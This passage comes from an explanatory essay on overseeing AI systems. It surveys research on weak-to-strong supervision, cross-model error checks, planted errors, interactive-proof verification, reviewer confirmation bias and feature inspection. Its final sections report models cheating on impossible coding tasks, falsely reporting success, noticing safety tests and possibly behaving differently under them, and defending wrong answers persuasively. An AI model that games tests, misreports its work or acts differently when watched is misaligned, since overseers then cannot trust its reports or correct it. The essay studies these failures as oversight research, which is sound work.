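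Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers and used those answers to simulate the specialists. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the estimate from rejections averaged 92.7%, the same as the score from the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, rejections gave 10.8% and ordinary answers gave 19.4%, but the estimate from rejections had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

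The simulated specialists never made mistakes. In the example with 300 questions, the estimated accuracy would drop by a full percentage point each time a real specialist wrongly ruled out a correct answer that the AI had chosen. An ophthalmologist who ruled out swelling because the photograph looked normal would make this mistake. The method suits questions that are too broad for any single expert, but it doesn't help when none of the experts can see the evidence.

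### Using one model to check another

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model. They had a small model label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model usually did better than the small one. They measured the improvement as a share of the gap between the small model's performance and the large model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60% and the large one scores 80% when trained on correct answers, then a score of 70% when trained on the small model's labels means the large model has recovered half the gap.

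GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its teacher was only at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The training method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. The researchers could measure this result only because they had the correct answers, which a real supervisor of a more capable system would lack.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute write in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents have since begun doing research to raise this same score. The researchers expect that agents will eventually propose such measures themselves. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would then affect all the research that relied on it.

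A second model can also help to find errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give one model's answer to another and calculate how improbable it is, using the probability the second model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 50% and 2%, their geometric mean is 10% and the disagreement score is 1/0.10, or 10. A high score suggests an error. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

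On general-knowledge multiple-choice questions, the score had an average AUC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school maths problems the two were closer, at 0.62 and 0.58. A check that took more computation, in which the second model solved each maths problem itself and the researchers compared the answers, reached 0.90.

The score could fail completely when two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. One pair had an AUC of 0.42 on trivia questions, which is worse than guessing. This is another case of correlated errors, since two models that have learned the same mistake will agree.

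Gorbett and Jana used only small models, and the second model was never less accurate than the first. Anyone supervising the most capable system available would have to compare it with weaker ones. A weaker model might assign a low probability to an answer because the answer is wrong, or because the question is too hard for the weaker model.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also test a reviewer by planting errors in the work it checks. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) did this with the free version of ChatGPT, using a student-style report on a chemistry experiment. One version was sound, and five others each contained a deliberate error. Lavinda asked the chatbot to evaluate each version in a separate conversation, then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, and finally asked it to go through the data line by line.

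The chatbot detected three of the five errors at first and all five after the challenge. One of the two it had missed was a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It had accepted the larger volume, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the purity of the product. After identifying the mistake, it still gave the same yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. A test should score both detection and correction, because a system can detect an error without correcting the result.

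The sound report was just as important, because it showed that the challenge also produced unfounded doubts about correct work. Planted errors measure a reviewer's sensitivity and sound cases measure its specificity, but Lavinda's counts, from one conversation per version, are too small to estimate either. Lavinda also summarises a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, who added one made-up detail to each patient description. Under ordinary instructions, six AI models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 83% of their outputs.

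People can plant only errors they understand, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes unlike human ones. They also point out that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A reviewer that detected every planted error could still miss most of the errors that people miss.

### Questions with known odds

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to limit the chance that a person accepts a false claim, however persuasive the AI is. In their example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If one of 100 requirements is broken, a single check has a 1% chance of finding it, however well the AI argues.

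The organiser keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. Each check that passes multiplies the total by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass that check, allowing for mistakes by the organiser. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim and ends the review. The organiser accepts the claim only if the total reaches 20. For a false claim, the total doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 and the organiser accepts the claim is at most 5%.

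The guarantee can require many passes. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, *q* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 99.1%, and the total reaches 20 only after 332 passes. Checking all 100 requirements twice would take 200 checks and miss a clash only about 1% of the time, provided the organiser's mistakes were unrelated.

Random checks work much better when a single error affects many of the possible checks. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, where each letter stands for a table of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five tests, each with a new random column, at most about 3% of the time. Each test takes far less arithmetic than calculating the product.

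Adding checks also makes it more likely that a correct claim will fail because the AI or the person checking it makes a mistake. If both do their part correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim passes five rounds in a row about 90% of the time.

Nobody has tested the method on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the questioner used ordinary conversation instead of checks with known odds, so the guarantee did not apply. When they told a model to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, the questioner accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. This rose to 18 of 198 when they also told the model that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing. On a harder exam, one questioner accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right.

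The main limit is that someone has to break the claim into parts that a person can check. A person can check a schedule one requirement at a time, but no one has found such parts in a retinal model's claim that a normal-looking macula is swollen.

### What a human reviewer adds

Many organisations rely on a person who reads an AI system's answer and decides whether to accept it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well this protects against wrong answers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a chatbot they knew was right most of the time, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

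People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted the chatbot's direct answers, they would have scored 75%. People gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, but the reported figures imply that they gave a wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

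Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. They did better on questions the chatbot had got wrong, but their overall advantage (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, again with 75% of the answers correct. The freelancers read each answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%.

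People were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirmed one true detail in an answer may have taken it as support for the whole answer.

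Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but the AI's answer did not clearly help those who saw it.

In a more hopeful earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, this was probably because people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy can beat the chatbot alone only as long as people know the answers to some questions that the chatbot gets wrong.

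The AI models in these experiments are old, but better models could make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and reviewers correct its wrong answers and change its right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as in the first experiment. In 1,000 answers, they would correct about four of the ten errors and introduce about 170 new ones. Reviewers would probably defer more to such an accurate model, so they would introduce fewer errors but also correct fewer.

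Reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that it doesn't influence them. The reading centre in the IDx-DR trial worked in a similar way, grading photographs without seeing the software's output. Reviewers also need evidence for their own answer, such as an OCT scan or a proof checker's result, because one who has only the AI's answer and a search engine may add very little protection.

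### Two models that give the same answers

Suppose one retinal model detects swelling and another detects which camera was used, but they give identical answers on every photograph anyone has collected. No accuracy test on those photographs can tell the models apart, and shortcut tests that swap cameras or reverse a correlation need photographs on which the models would differ. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, has described this as a general problem for oversight and proposed inspecting models' internal features instead of their answers.

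Marks and colleagues demonstrated the idea in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a small language model to identify a person's profession from a short biography, using only male professors and female nurses. The model could therefore do equally well on the training data by learning either gender or profession. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified gender with 87% accuracy and profession with only 62%.

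The researchers then showed that they could have discovered this without the balanced set:

1. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.
2. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the original biographies.
3. They looked at the text that activated each feature and judged that 55 of the 67 were related to gender.
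4. They switched off those 55 features, and accuracy at identifying profession rose to 89%. Retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data.

The method depends on people recognising what a feature represents. This is easy for pronouns, but Marks expects it to fail in harder cases. For example, if one classifier detects whether a statement is true and another detects whether clever people believe it, their features may respond to the same examples and look the same to a person.

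Retinal photographs present a similar difficulty. A feature that responded to hidden swelling would activate on photographs that look normal to everyone. Researchers could use OCT scans to find what those eyes had in common, but then the inspection would again depend on an outside measurement.

### Where the comparison fails

A large language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a retinal model performs the same calculation whether a photograph comes from a trial or a clinic. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. The clue can be as trivial as a file name. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py".

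A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it behaves better during one. But locking a model before a trial no longer guarantees that it will behave the same way afterwards, because it may respond differently outside the trial even if its software hasn't changed. Random audits of real use, like the one of Google's system in India, are less vulnerable to this problem because auditors examine answers the system has already given to real users. The auditors still need a way to tell which answers were right.

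AI developers also hope to use AI systems to check other AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next, slightly more capable version is safe. The optimistic argument is that small steps should keep this research within the agents' abilities. At first, people would set the direction and judge the evidence, then hand over more of the work as the agents improved.

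Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if no agent tries to deceive. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one. Whether a retina is thicker than 250 micrometres, by contrast, has a clear answer.

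Errors can also be correlated across a body of evidence. Suppose each of ten safety studies has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and are useless, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time. AI agents trained on the same data may share more assumptions than human researchers do, and nobody may know which assumptions they share.

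Another difference is whether there is time to correct mistakes. When the Bangkok model for macular edema did badly on photographs from Australia and India, researchers could measure the failure on stored data and build a better model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that other sciences also correct their mistakes this way, but that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the error. It is therefore not acceptable to test such an assessment by waiting for the outcome.

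Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and doesn't show how likely this failure is. It cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. These failures were easy to identify because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They also think breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones could help, provided people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Nobody yet knows how often that is true of safety research.

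Researchers could test oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, so that they know the right answers but the people supervising the AI don't. Retinal photographs with matching OCT scans would suit this. Researchers could give ophthalmologists a model's claims about hidden swelling, some of them false, and measure whether a method helped the ophthalmologists reject the false claims without rejecting the true ones.
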